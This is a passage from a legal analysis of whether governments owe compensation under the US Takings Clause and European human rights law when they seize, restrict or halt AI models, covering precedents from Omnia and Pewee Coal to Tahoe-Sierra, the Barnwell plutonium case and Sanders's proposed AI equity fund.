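Customers who lose a service usually have no claim against the government, even if the developer does. The Omnia Commercial Company had contracted to buy steel plate from a Pennsylvania mill below the market price. In 1917 the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for the following year and told the mill not to fill Omnia's order. The Supreme Court accepted in Omnia Commercial v. United States (1923) that the contract was property, but held that the government had taken only the steel, not the contract. If officials seized the example firm's chips, the government would owe the firm for them. A hospital that had built its appointment system on the firm's model would probably get nothing from the government, and would have to check whether its contract gave it a claim against the firm.

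The government can also cancel a contract outright. Congress once tried to avoid paying on insurance policies that the government had sold to soldiers during the First World War. In Lynch v. United States (1934), the Supreme Court ruled against it and said that valid contracts are property. But in Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (1986), the Court said that a law that destroys contractual rights is not always a taking. Shapiro, Burrus and Latner write in *Brief of Prof. Richard A. Epstein and the Manhattan Institute* that appeals courts have disagreed since then about how much of Lynch survives.

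That brief urged the Supreme Court to hear King v. United States. A 2014 law let private pension plans cut benefits they already owed if the government approved. The retirees who sued had each lost more than $1,000 a month, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *King v. United States*. In August 2025 the Federal Circuit held that this was not a physical taking and that the retirees had not proved a regulatory one. On 1 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Federal Circuit Takings Ruling In Pension Case* (2026). The Federal Circuit's reasoning still binds the Court of Federal Claims, although the Supreme Court's refusal does not endorse it.

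According to Shapiro and colleagues, the Federal Circuit accepts that the government takes an intangible asset when it keeps the asset or gives it to someone else, but is more lenient when the government destroys it. Under that approach, a state that took over the example firm's customer contracts and collected the fees would be more likely to owe compensation than one that declared the contracts void, though the firm would lose the same amount. Shapiro and colleagues would require payment whenever the government deliberately destroys a contract it knows about, but not when a law incidentally frustrates one. Omnia is a difficult precedent for their rule because the officials in that case knew about the order and told the mill not to fill it.

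It is also unclear whether the Takings Clause protects patents. The Supreme Court wrote in 1882, and repeated in Horne, that the government can't use a patented invention without paying, but neither decision depended on that point. In Oil States v. Greene's Energy (2018), the Court called a patent a "public franchise", which an agency may sometimes cancel, but warned against reading the decision too broadly. The uncertainty matters less in practice because a statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets patent owners claim compensation when the federal government uses their inventions.

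### What counts as a possession in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights has a wider idea of property. It asks whether the applicant had an asset of economic value, whatever national law calls it. In Van Marle v. the Netherlands (1986), the authorities had refused to register several practising accountants under a new law. The Court held that the clientele the accountants had built up through their own work was a possession. In Tre Traktörer v. Sweden (1989), it treated a restaurant's economic interests in its alcohol licence as possessions too, because losing the licence damaged the goodwill and value of the business. A developer with a licence would therefore find it easier in Strasbourg than in Washington to prove that it owned something. Proving this wouldn't be enough to win the case, since the accountants and the restaurant both lost their property claims.

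Intellectual property counts too. In Anheuser-Busch v. Portugal (2007), a dispute over the name Budweiser, the Court treated even an application to register a trade mark as property. Secret weights with a market value would probably qualify.

A legitimate expectation can also be a possession, but it needs a firm basis in a statute, settled case law or an official act. The applicants in Pine Valley Developments v. Ireland (1991) had bought land in reliance on an outline planning permission, which the Irish Supreme Court later declared void. The European Court of Human Rights held that the permission had nevertheless given them a legitimate expectation of being able to build. A developer with written approval for a model could rely on Pine Valley even if the agency turned out to have had no power to approve it, but a developer that had merely assumed that no regulator would object could not.

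Future income becomes a possession only when the applicant has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it, because the Convention protects only what people already have. After Britain banned most handguns, a firearms dealer complained that its business had lost value. In Ian Edgar (Liverpool) v. the United Kingdom (2000), the Court excluded the part of the complaint that valued the business by its future earnings, because this was in effect a claim for lost income.

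If the example firm's model were off for twenty days, the firm's existing customer base and the money customers already owed under signed contracts would count as possessions, but the $300 million the firm would otherwise have earned would not. Describing the loss as a fall in the model's $20 billion value would not help much if that value is only an estimate of the same future earnings.

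## United States law: seizure, restriction of use and temporary halts

Once a developer has shown that it owned the property, an American court asks what the government did with it. The government almost always has to pay if it took possession or control, even if it returned the property a few months later. If it only forbade a use, it usually owes nothing unless the owner persuades a judge that the restriction went too far.

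### Taking possession or control

On 1 May 1943, President Roosevelt ordered his Interior Secretary to take possession of the country's coal mines to avert a national strike. At the Pewee Coal Company's mine, as elsewhere, company officials had to run the business as agents of the government, fly the American flag, and put up placards reading "United States Property!" The government kept control until October. In United States v. Pewee Coal (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking and disagreed only about how much compensation was due. The Court upheld an award of $2,241.26, against an operating loss of $36,128.96.

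The government can therefore take an AI system without removing any chips. If it ordered the example firm's engineers to keep running the newest model, but for federal agencies and on federal instructions, the firm would be in much the same position as Pewee.

In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), raisin growers had to set aside 47 per cent of their crop for a government committee in one year and 30 per cent in the next. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking because title to the raisins passed to the committee. The government argued that the growers had kept the most important part of their property, a share of any profit when the committee sold the raisins, but the Court considered this irrelevant to whether there had been a taking. It accepted that a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much without requiring the government to compensate them, but Chief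 Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution is "concerned with means as well as ends".

If officials took the example firm's chips for eighteen days, the government would owe compensation, but it would probably owe nothing if they ordered the firm to leave the chips switched off for the same period, even though the firm would lose the same income.

Some orders are hard to classify as either seizures or restrictions on use. If officials padlocked a data centre and kept the key, the firm could argue that they had excluded it from its own building. The government would reply that the padlock only enforced a ban on use. The firm's argument would be stronger if it also couldn't enter to repair the machines or remove them for sale. The classification of a rule requiring a monitoring device on every chip might depend on who owned the device. In the 1982 cable television case, the cable company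 owned the equipment on the landlords' buildings. The Supreme Court noted that the state could still require landlords to provide their own smoke detectors and mailboxes.

Copied weights are a harder case because the developer still has the file. Horne helps the developer, since the Court does not ask whether a physical appropriation has deprived the owner of all valuable use. But in Monsanto, the pesticide case, the Court examined the company's expectations, which would have been unnecessary if every government use of a secret were automatically a taking. The developer has a strong claim if officials run the copy for their own purposes, but a much weaker one if it agreed to supply the copy for a safety test and officials deleted the file afterwards.

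### Inspectors inside a laboratory

Sending inspectors into a laboratory also interferes with the owner's control, because an owner normally has the right to keep people out. California once let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), six Supreme Court justices held that this was a taking even though the organisers' access was intermittent.

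But the majority made exceptions. Isolated trespasses are not takings, and neither is entry that the law has long allowed, such as entry to make an arrest. The government can also require access in return for a benefit such as a licence. Roberts expected most health and safety inspections to fall under this last exception, as long as the access relates to the risk and is roughly proportionate to it.

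Since developers generally sell to Americans without a federal licence, officials may have no benefit to offer in return for access. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, thinks the decision also lets the government require access without payment to avoid a risk to the public. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the ruling might endanger many ordinary inspection programmes, and Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works Unconstitutional Taking* agrees.

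An inspector who reads test results and watches a training run would probably fall within the exceptions. The government would have more trouble defending inspectors who used the developer's chips for unrelated work. If officials had demanded free computing from Anthropic as a condition of lifting the June 2026 order, the company could have relied on Horne, which held that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest.

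### Closing the gold mines

The nearest precedent for a halt comes from the Second World War. Copper and copper miners were in short supply in 1942. That October the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, ordered nonessential gold mines to close within sixty days. Officials hoped the gold miners would move to copper mines. The owners kept their mines and machinery and could do enough maintenance to keep the mines safe, but they could not dig for gold until the board revoked the order on 30 June 1945.

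In United States v. Central Eureka Mining (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation because it had not occupied or used the mines, and the owners' losses were "incidental" to a lawful regulation.

Nobody had suggested that gold mining was dangerous, so a government lawyer defending a mistaken halt could cite the case without proving that the model posed a real threat. The closure lasted nearly 33 months and achieved little. The majority admitted that the number of miners who moved to copper was "disappointingly small", but it was satisfied that officials had made a reasoned decision. It added in a footnote that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction, not compensation. In Lingle v. Chevron (2005), the Court went further and held that a regulation's failure to achieve its purpose does not make it a taking. Proof that a halt was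 pointless therefore gives a developer a good argument for lifting the order but does not entitle it to compensation.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in the gold case, pointed out that no other wartime order had, by its terms, forced a lawful and productive industry to shut down. The order achieved the government's aims of idling the mines and releasing the miners, and Harlan could see no practical difference between that and a temporary seizure. He objected to making compensation depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag", as officials had done at Pewee.

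His argument fits a halted model well. An agency that fears a model usually wants to stop anyone from running it and has no wish to own it, so a halt is enough.

A developer can also distinguish the majority's reasoning. The majority compared temporary limits on business with the lives that people lose in war without compensation, and that comparison has less force in peacetime. The board had also closed almost a whole industry, exempting only small mines and those that produced enough strategic metals, whereas Lutnick's letter of June 2026 covered two models from one company. Even so, Central Eureka is still the government's best case, because the Court refused compensation to owners who had endangered nobody and could not operate at all.

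### When a ban destroys all value

In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), the Supreme Court set a stricter rule, under which a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking unless long-standing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots where he planned to build houses. Two years later South Carolina banned new homes on that part of the coast, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless.

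If the government permanently banned the example firm's newest model, the firm would want to rely on Lucas, because a model that nobody may run has about as little commercial use as a beach lot where nobody may build. But Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion distinguished land from personal property. He wrote that because states have traditionally exercised close control over commerce, an owner of goods should know that a new regulation might make them "economically worthless".

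In Horne, the Supreme Court quoted that passage and did not reject it, holding only that it concerned limits on use and did not allow the government to seize goods without paying. Lower courts have disagreed about how broadly the passage applies. The Fourth Circuit relied on it in 2020 in rejecting a claim over a Maryland ban on devices that make guns fire faster. The Federal Circuit has considered total-loss claims over eggs and barges, but found that the owners had not lost everything.

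Weights are not land, which favours the government. But Scalia was thinking mainly of goods whose only profitable use is sale or manufacture for sale. A developer usually keeps its weights and charges customers to use the model, so the weights are a little more like a rented building than goods for sale. No court appears to have decided whether this matters. The government could also argue that the model had not lost all its value if the firm could still use it for internal research, or repair it and apply to offer it to customers again.

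### Penn Central's three factors

When neither automatic rule applies, judges use the test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978). They weigh the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action, as Judge Torruella did in the Massachusetts tobacco case. In Penn Central, the city had designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could still run the station profitably.

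Owners most often fail on economic impact. In 1990 the Department of Agriculture began restricting sales of eggs from flocks traced to salmonella outbreaks. Rose Acre Farms, a large producer based in Indiana, had to sell many of the eggs from three farms for pasteurisation, at a lower price. The trial court calculated that the company's return on the eggs had fallen by 219 per cent, because a profit had turned into a larger loss. In Rose Acre Farms v. United States (2009), the Federal Circuit thought the 10.6 per cent fall in the eggs' value was a better measure, and it found no taking. An AI company with large revenues and thin profits could also show a very large percentage loss by measuring its lost profits, but a judge might not accept that measure.

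In Maritrans v. United States (2003), the owner of a fleet of oil barges challenged a law, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, that phased out tank vessels without double hulls. The Federal Circuit found that a 13.1 per cent loss of value was too small to support the claim. In CCA Associates v. United States (2011), which concerned a temporary restriction on an apartment owner, it wrote that it knew of no case where a court had found a taking for a loss below 50 per cent. Fifty per cent isn't a formal minimum, but a developer with a smaller loss would need unusually strong arguments on the other two factors.

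To assess an owner's expectations, the Federal Circuit asks whether the owner worked in a highly regulated industry, knew about the problem that led to the regulation, and could have anticipated the government's response. Maritrans lost on this point too, because officials had been discussing double hulls since the 1970s. The example firm could say that it needed no licence for its American sales. But developers often publish warnings about their own models, and Anthropic had built safeguards against cyberattacks into Fable, so it could hardly claim that it didn't know about that risk. Its better argument is that nobody could have expected officials to use export law to impose an immediate worldwide licence requirement.

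The character of the government's action is the least predictable factor. Protecting public health usually counts in the government's favour, as it did in Rose Acre, and separate rules may remove the duty to pay for property that is itself dangerous. A developer would stress that the order singled it out and left competitors with similar models free to take its customers. Armstrong, the boat suppliers' case, helps the developer most on this point.

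### How long the halt lasts

A government may still owe compensation for a halt after lifting it. In First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles (1987), a flood had destroyed the buildings at a church campground, and the county then banned construction in the area. The Supreme Court held that if a restriction amounts to a taking, the government must pay for the time it was in force, even after withdrawing it. The Court did not decide whether the ban was a taking, and a California court later decided that it was not. A developer relying on First English would therefore first have to prove that the halt was a taking.

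That is difficult if the halt is temporary. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), a planning agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a new plan. The owners argued that the total-loss rule should apply to those months because they had lost all use of their land. Six justices disagreed, reasoning that land under a temporary ban keeps some value because the owner can use it later. The majority concluded that judges should apply Penn Central and consider the length of the delay as one factor, although it thought a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

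An AI model may never regain its value after a halt. The example firm's newest model is worth $20 billion and brings in $45 million a day after computing costs. At that rate, and ignoring interest, its valuation equals about 444 days of income, or just under 15 months. A 32-month halt would outlast the model's commercial life. A developer could fairly argue that such a halt amounts to a permanent ban and that judges should measure its length against the life of the property. The majority's reasoning in Tahoe-Sierra gives this argument some support, because it depended on land recovering its value.

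The argument is weak when a halt is short. Lutnick's letter and the lifting of the controls were 18 days apart, about 4 per cent of those 444 days.

### Choosing the denominator

A court measures economic impact as a fraction, so it has to decide which property's value belongs in the denominator. At a net loss of $15 million a day, the example firm loses $270 million over eighteen days. For a permanent ban, the table assumes the firm loses the model's full $20 billion value.

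| Measure | Loss | Share of the firm's value | Share of the model's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-day halt | $270 million | 0.27% | 1.35% |
| Permanent ban | $20 billion | 20% | 100% |

The choice makes no practical difference to the short halt, because both percentages are far below the losses in Rose Acre and Maritrans, where the claims failed. If the court considers only the newest model, the firm could argue that earnings from its older models should not reduce the loss. Excluding those earnings would raise the loss to $810 million, which is still only about 4 per cent of the newest model's value.

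For a permanent ban, the choice could decide the case. A claim based on a 20 per cent loss would almost certainly fail under Penn Central. A claim based on a 100 per cent loss would be very strong under Penn Central and might also qualify for the total-loss rule. If customers kept moving to the older models, the firm's overall loss would be less than 20 per cent, which would further strengthen the government's case.

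The Supreme Court considered this problem in Murr v. Wisconsin (2017). Four siblings owned two adjoining lots beside the St. Croix River and wanted to sell one of them. Local rules prevented them from selling or building on the lots separately because each had too little suitable land. An appraisal valued the two lots at $771,000 as separate building sites and $698,300 together under the rules, a loss of about 9 per cent. The loss on the lot they wanted to sell, taken alone, would have been about 90 per cent, from about $398,000 to $40,000. Five justices treated the lots as one property and found no taking.

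The majority in Murr considered how state and local law treated the land, its physical characteristics, and how the restriction on one part affected the value of the rest. The majority wrote this test for land, and applying it to an AI model gives mixed results. State trade secret law can protect one model's weights separately, and a developer can sell access to that model under a separate name and at a separate price. But a developer's models share chips, staff and customers, and a halt on one increases the earnings of the others. The majority gave weight to a similar benefit in Murr, because the second lot gave the siblings more privacy and space.

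Roberts dissented in Murr and would normally have used the property boundaries that state law draws, which would help the firm treat its newest model as separate property. The parties might still dispute what counts as one model. If Fable and Mythos are a single piece of property, Anthropic recovered partial use of it when the government let some organisations return to Mythos, four days before it released Fable.

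### TikTok's claim

One technology company, TikTok, has already lost a takings claim under the total-loss rule. In April 2024 Congress ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app to an approved buyer or see it banned in the United States. TikTok argued in TikTok v. Garland that the law was a taking because it would destroy the company's American business.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the takings claim in December 2024. The judges reasoned that the company had not lost everything, because ByteDance could sell TikTok's American business or spin off the whole of TikTok. TikTok argued that a sale was impractical, but the judges answered that one of the main obstacles was China's export restrictions, which Congress had not created. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but it considered only the free speech claim, not the takings claim.

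An AI regulator could use the same reasoning if it ordered a model offline only until the safeguards improved, because the developer could still sell the model again after making the repair, however expensive. The developer would have a better argument if nobody knew how to make the repair. In TikTok's case the judges could blame a foreign government for the obstacle, but here the regulator would have set a condition that the developer could not meet.

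### Sanders's plan to take half the stock

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would leave companies free to run their models but give the public half of the stock in the largest AI businesses. The bill would cover businesses with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI and give companies 90 days to separate their AI operations from everything else, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. If a company later issued more shares, the government would also receive half of those, Axios reports in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Sanders's Senate office estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by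 Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that developers built AI on "the accumulated knowledge, creativity and labor of mankind", mostly without permission or payment. He thinks the public should share the wealth that a public resource produces, as Alaskans share the state's oil revenue. He also wants the government to use its votes and board seats to block decisions that would harm people.

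The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that this is confiscation, whatever Sanders calls it. He reasons that stock is private property, and that taking half of someone's house is still a taking. If Congress could avoid compensation by calling a seizure a tax, he argues, it could take a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land. He also rejects the appeal to common knowledge, because it would apply equally to phones, refrigerators and his own writing. If developers used creative work illegally, he thinks the creators should sue, since giving stock to the government would not compensate them.

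*Sharing the Algorithm*, by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, predicted that owners would call the tax a taking. It also predicted that opponents might call it a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Courts do not normally treat ordinary taxes as takings, so the takings claim depends largely on whether a payment in stock qualifies as a tax. On that question, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, also by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, relies on a 1929 decision in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay.

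In Horne, the government relied on the same oyster case, but the Supreme Court distinguished it because Maryland's oysters had belonged to the state, while the raisins were "the fruit of the growers' labor". If judges accepted Sanders's description of AI as the product of a public resource, AI stock would be more like the oysters. But Maryland owned its oysters under state law, and no comparable law makes the federal government the owner of human knowledge. Much of the training material also belongs to individual authors and publishers. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes a similar point about the funds in Norway and Alaska. Leddy reports that their money came from resources those governments already owned or controlled.

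The plan's defenders could also argue that no investor would have to hand over a share, because companies would pay in newly issued ones. If the example firm had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the fund, and its existing owners would keep all their shares but hold only half the company. The government could call this a loss of value and ask for the more lenient Penn Central test. However, it would have acquired half the votes and about $50 billion of a $100 billion firm. That is much closer to Horne than to the gold mines, so Somin probably has the stronger argument under current law.

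A negotiated stake would be harder to challenge. President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have discussed a voluntary public ownership arrangement. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) count more than twenty companies in which the administration has already acquired stakes. They doubt that such deals are fully voluntary when the government also controls contracts and regulatory approvals. Somin has legal objections to this approach too, but considers it less obviously unconstitutional than the Sanders plan. A developer that gave up shares to end a halt costing it $15 million a day would have signed an agreement, so it would have to prove that officials had coerced it.

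## United States law: when danger removes the duty to pay

Danger can excuse the government from paying even for property it has physically taken or destroyed. Government lawyers often argue this by citing the police power in general terms, but courts have accepted the argument for several different reasons. The owner may never have had a right to the harmful use, an emergency may have forced officials to sacrifice some property to save the rest, or officials may have seized the property to enforce the law. These reasons require different evidence and lead to different results when officials turn out to have been wrong.

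### Harmful uses the owner had no right to

The Supreme Court greatly extended the reasoning of Mugler, the brewery case, in Hadacheck v. Sebastian (1915). Hadacheck made bricks on land that was outside Los Angeles when he bought it. As the city grew, it annexed the area and banned brickmaking there because the smoke and dust bothered the new neighbours. Hadacheck said the land was worth about $800,000 as a brickyard and no more than $60,000 for anything else, but the Court upheld the ban. A use can therefore be lawful when the owner invests and become harmful later because of what others build nearby.

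In Lucas, the beachfront case, Justice Scalia thought this reasoning too easy to abuse. One could describe a ban on beach houses as preventing harm to the coast or, equally well, as giving the public a free nature reserve. South Carolina's highest court had ruled against Lucas because it considered his houses a harmful use, and the Supreme Court's official summary, reprinted by the Utah Department of Commerce (2013), lists this as an error. The state had to rely on existing nuisance or property law instead. A judge decides whether a use is a nuisance by considering how much harm it does, how valuable it is to society, and how easily the owner or the government could prevent the harm another way.

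Scalia's example was a nuclear power plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The government can order the owner to remove it without paying, even if nobody knew about the fault when the plant was built, because new knowledge can turn a permissible use into a nuisance. A government lawyer would argue that an AI model's newly discovered ability to attack power grids is like the fault. But the example assumes that the fault exists. If the surveyors had misread their instruments, the plant would never have been a nuisance, and the government would not have had this reason for not paying.

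In 2018 the federal firearms agency wrongly decided that the existing ban on machine guns covered bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. It gave owners 90 days to destroy the devices or hand them in, without compensation. In McCutchen v. United States (2021), the Federal Circuit held that the owners had no takings claim. They had bought the devices subject to the machine gun ban and to the agency's authority to interpret it, so they had never had a secure right to keep them.

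Three years later, in Garland v. Cargill, the Supreme Court held that a bump stock is not a machine gun. That undermines the reasoning in McCutchen, but the owners then had only about nine months left to sue over the rule, because the usual six-year limit ran out in about March 2025. A developer who thinks that officials have misread export law could likewise run out of time to sue if it waits for another company's case to prove it.

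### The plutonium plant at Barnwell

The closest American precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it has hurt anyone involves a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building it in 1971 to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel so that power companies could reuse it. Plutonium can also be used in bombs. The plant cost $360 million and employed 300 people just before its planned opening in 1977, according to GlobeSt's *Abandoned Nuclear Site Gets New Life* (2000).

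Federal law required one permit to build a reprocessing plant and another to run it, and Allied-General had only the first. In 1974 India tested an atomic device using plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, hoping to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, and in December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped considering most of the licence applications. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but Allied-General sued for $500 million instead of reviving its application.

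In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, the trial judge, Judge Yannello, concluded that the government had "encouraged and exhorted" private companies to enter the business, and had then given up domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in its efforts to get other countries to agree. Both conclusions should have helped the company. It looks rather like the boat suppliers in *Armstrong*, since it lost its plant to help the government win a diplomatic benefit for everyone. But Yannello ruled against it. He thought the claim was premature because the company had never obtained a final decision on its licence. He also held that there had been no taking, because the company had built the plant under a statute that already directed regulators to consider national defence.

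The Federal Circuit agreed in February 1988 that the government had not taken the plant, and ordered the trial court to dismiss the claim for good. The Justice Department's *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988), a brief opposing Supreme Court review, sets out the court's reasons. The judges considered it "dispositive" that nobody has a right to use property in a way "injurious to the safety of the general public", and counted the spread of nuclear weapons as such an injury.

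The judges also gave an independent reason, which was that Allied-General knew it needed a licence and that the commission could refuse one on security grounds, including unforeseen ones. Given "the novelty of nuclear fission, the fearsome effect of its use in war", they would not assume that the government had promised to ignore new dangers. Officials had urged the company to build but never guaranteed it a licence, so their encouragement did not make the government liable either. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

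The decision is very useful to a government that wants to halt AI because of a predicted harm. The Barnwell plant had not injured anybody, but officials feared that thieves or foreign governments would misuse plutonium, much as officials now fear that someone will steal model weights. The court relied on Carter's judgement that reprocessing threatened the country's defence. Reagan changed the policy four years later, but this did not entitle the owners to compensation for the years in between.

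However, its reasoning about public safety is less secure than it was in 1988, because Lucas later restricted that argument, at least for land that loses all its value. Even the Justice Department preferred to rely on the licence, and argued that the Supreme Court didn't need to consider the safety question. This matters for AI developers because they need no such licence to sell in the United States. If Congress introduced one, a company that trained a model afterwards would be in much the same position as Allied-General. The Supreme Court warned in a 1961 reactor case that a builder with only a construction permit accepts that "all its funds may go for naught".

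The government would have owed compensation if it had run the plant itself. The Atomic Energy Act requires payment when the commission occupies or operates a private nuclear facility, as the Justice Department acknowledged.

The halt also hurt a supplier, NL Industries, which had built a costly fleet of vehicles to carry used fuel to Barnwell and could no longer use it. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States*, Judge Nichols (1988) relied on Omnia, the steel case, to hold that losing a customer was not a taking. NL Industries could still pursue a separate claim that the government had broken an implied contract. A cloud company that built a data centre for a model the government then halted would lose a takings claim for the same reason.

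### Emergencies and forced choices

The Takings Clause may also allow the government to destroy harmless property without paying, if that is the only way to stop a disaster. In Bowditch v. Boston (1879), the Supreme Court held that an owner had no claim after firefighters demolished a building to stop a fire from spreading, even though the building was not yet burning. The Court decided the case under Massachusetts law, but later courts have applied its reasoning to the Takings Clause.

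United States v. Caltex (1952) arose from the Japanese invasion of the Philippines. The US Army requisitioned oil depots near Manila on 25 December 1941 and blew them up on 31 December, as Japanese troops were entering the area. It paid the oil companies for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the depots. The Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing more.

Officials who deleted a model's weights while foreign hackers were copying them would have a good argument under Caltex that the government owes no compensation. That argument would fail if they instead moved the weights to a military server and used them.

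The danger in Miller v. Schoene (1928) was less immediate. A fungus that lived on red cedars was ruining nearby apple orchards, so a Virginia official ordered the owners of some cedars to cut them down. The owners received $100 for the cost of felling the trees and nothing for their value. The Supreme Court reasoned that Virginia had to choose which property to save, because doing nothing would have sacrificed the orchards. The state could favor the orchards, which were worth more to the public, whether or not the cedars were legally a nuisance.

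Suppose the example firm's model can exploit a flaw in banking software, and the banks need two weeks to repair it. Officials could cite Miller and say they were choosing the banks over the model. They would have to show that the two were in conflict, and that slowing or filtering the model's answers would not have protected the banks. The firm would reply that Miller decided whether Virginia's order satisfied due process, and that the Supreme Court has since developed much stricter rules on when the government must pay.

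The Federal Circuit has set a demanding test for emergencies. In 2008 the US Forest Service burned trees on and near private land in northern California to deprive a wildfire of fuel. The owners said the wildfire would never have reached their land, and that they had lost 1,782 acres of timber worth about $6.6 million. The trial court dismissed the claim because the government had been fighting a fire. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States*, Judge Benson (2013) held that this was not enough, and that the government must show an actual emergency, an imminent danger, and a response that was actually necessary. He noted that only about 2 per cent of the surrounding national forest was burning, and asked why the Forest Service had not burned its own trees instead.

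The owner must also show that the government caused the loss. In McDonough v. United States (2025), described in McGuireWoods' *Court Addresses Government Liability for Federal Wildfire Suppression Efforts* (2025), Montana ranchers claimed compensation for grass and timber that the Forest Service had burned. In its opinion, published by Justia, the court considers whether the ranchers would have suffered the loss even without the burning, and then turns to necessity. A developer that was about to switch off its own model would have trouble proving that a halt caused it any loss.

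TrinCo does not settle what happens when officials reasonably believe in an emergency that does not exist. The Supreme Court addressed this question in Mitchell v. Harmony (1851), in which an American officer had forced a trader to accompany his troops during the war with Mexico, and the trader lost his goods. The Court held the officer personally liable because there had been no urgent need. It added that an officer with good grounds for believing in a danger is not liable if his information proves false, but it thought the government would then have to compensate the owner. In Caltex, the Court limited that remark to property that the army takes for its own use.

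In Brewer v. State (2014), a wildfire case, the Alaska Supreme Court judged necessity by the circumstances at the time of the taking, according to Midpage's *Trinco Investment Company v. United States* (2017). The government might therefore not have to pay for a mistaken halt if officials had good evidence when they acted.

### Pandemic closures

Courts mostly rejected takings claims over COVID-19 closures without having to decide how far necessity extends. In Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf (2020), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found no taking when the governor closed businesses he considered non-essential, because the closures were temporary. In Blackburn v. Dare County (2023), the Fourth Circuit weighed the Penn Central factors and found no taking when a North Carolina county kept a couple from their beach house for 45 days.

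The owners in these cases lost even though no one proved that their shop or house would have spread the virus. A government defending a short halt would likewise argue that a temporary halt isn't a taking, in which case officials don't need to prove an emergency. The government had less success when it interfered with owners' control over who occupied their buildings. In Darby, the Federal Circuit let the landlords pursue their claim despite the pandemic.

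### Property seized to enforce the law

In 2000, the wholesaler AmeriSource delivered drugs worth $150,826.26 to a pharmacy whose owners were under indictment. Prosecutors seized the drugs as evidence. AmeriSource still owned them and had done nothing wrong. It asked for them back before they expired and offered to let the prosecutors keep a sample, but the prosecutors said they needed everything. They never used the drugs as evidence, and the drugs were worthless by the time the case ended.

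In *AmeriSource Corporation v. United States*, the Federal Circuit refused compensation. Judge Young (2008) conceded that this might seem unfair, but held that property seized to enforce criminal law is not taken for "public use", even if its owner is innocent. The property must have some connection to the investigation, and owners can protect themselves by asking a court to return it, which AmeriSource had tried. Young relied partly on a case in which customs officers held computer fans for four years because they suspected the labels were counterfeit. When the importer got the fans back, they were worth only their scrap value.

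This rule could be expensive for an AI company. If investigators seized the example firm's $8 billion of chips as evidence of smuggling, the chips could lose much of their value before a trial ended, and the firm might receive no compensation even if a supplier had committed the crime. A halt is harder to justify this way. The June 2026 letter, for example, threatened Anthropic with penalties for future violations and did not seize anything as evidence of a past one.

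Some of Young's language in AmeriSource could cover every safety law, because he suggested that the government owes no payment whenever it uses a power other than eminent domain, its power to force owners to sell their property. The Federal Circuit has not gone that far since. Although food safety and firefighting are classic uses of the police power, the court weighed the egg producer's losses in Rose Acre a year later and required proof of an emergency in TrinCo. AmeriSource therefore seems safest as authority for seizures connected with an investigation or prosecution.

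### Wrecked houses and the wrong address

Courts disagree most openly about police raids. In 2020, police in McKinney, Texas, trying to reach an armed kidnapper hiding in Vicki Baker's house, fired dozens of tear gas grenades, blew open the doors and flattened a fence, causing about $50,000 of damage. A jury awarded Baker nearly $60,000, but the Fifth Circuit overturned the award. It held that the Takings Clause requires no payment when it was objectively necessary for officers to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

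The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in November 2024. Justice Sotomayor (2024), joined by Justice Gorsuch, explained in *Baker v. City of McKinney* why she thought the question remained open. She read Bowditch and Caltex as cases about inevitable destruction, and found it unclear whether the same rule should apply to the damage to Baker's house, which was necessary but not inevitable. Her distinction would help a developer whose model was halted, because most models would keep earning money if the government did not intervene.

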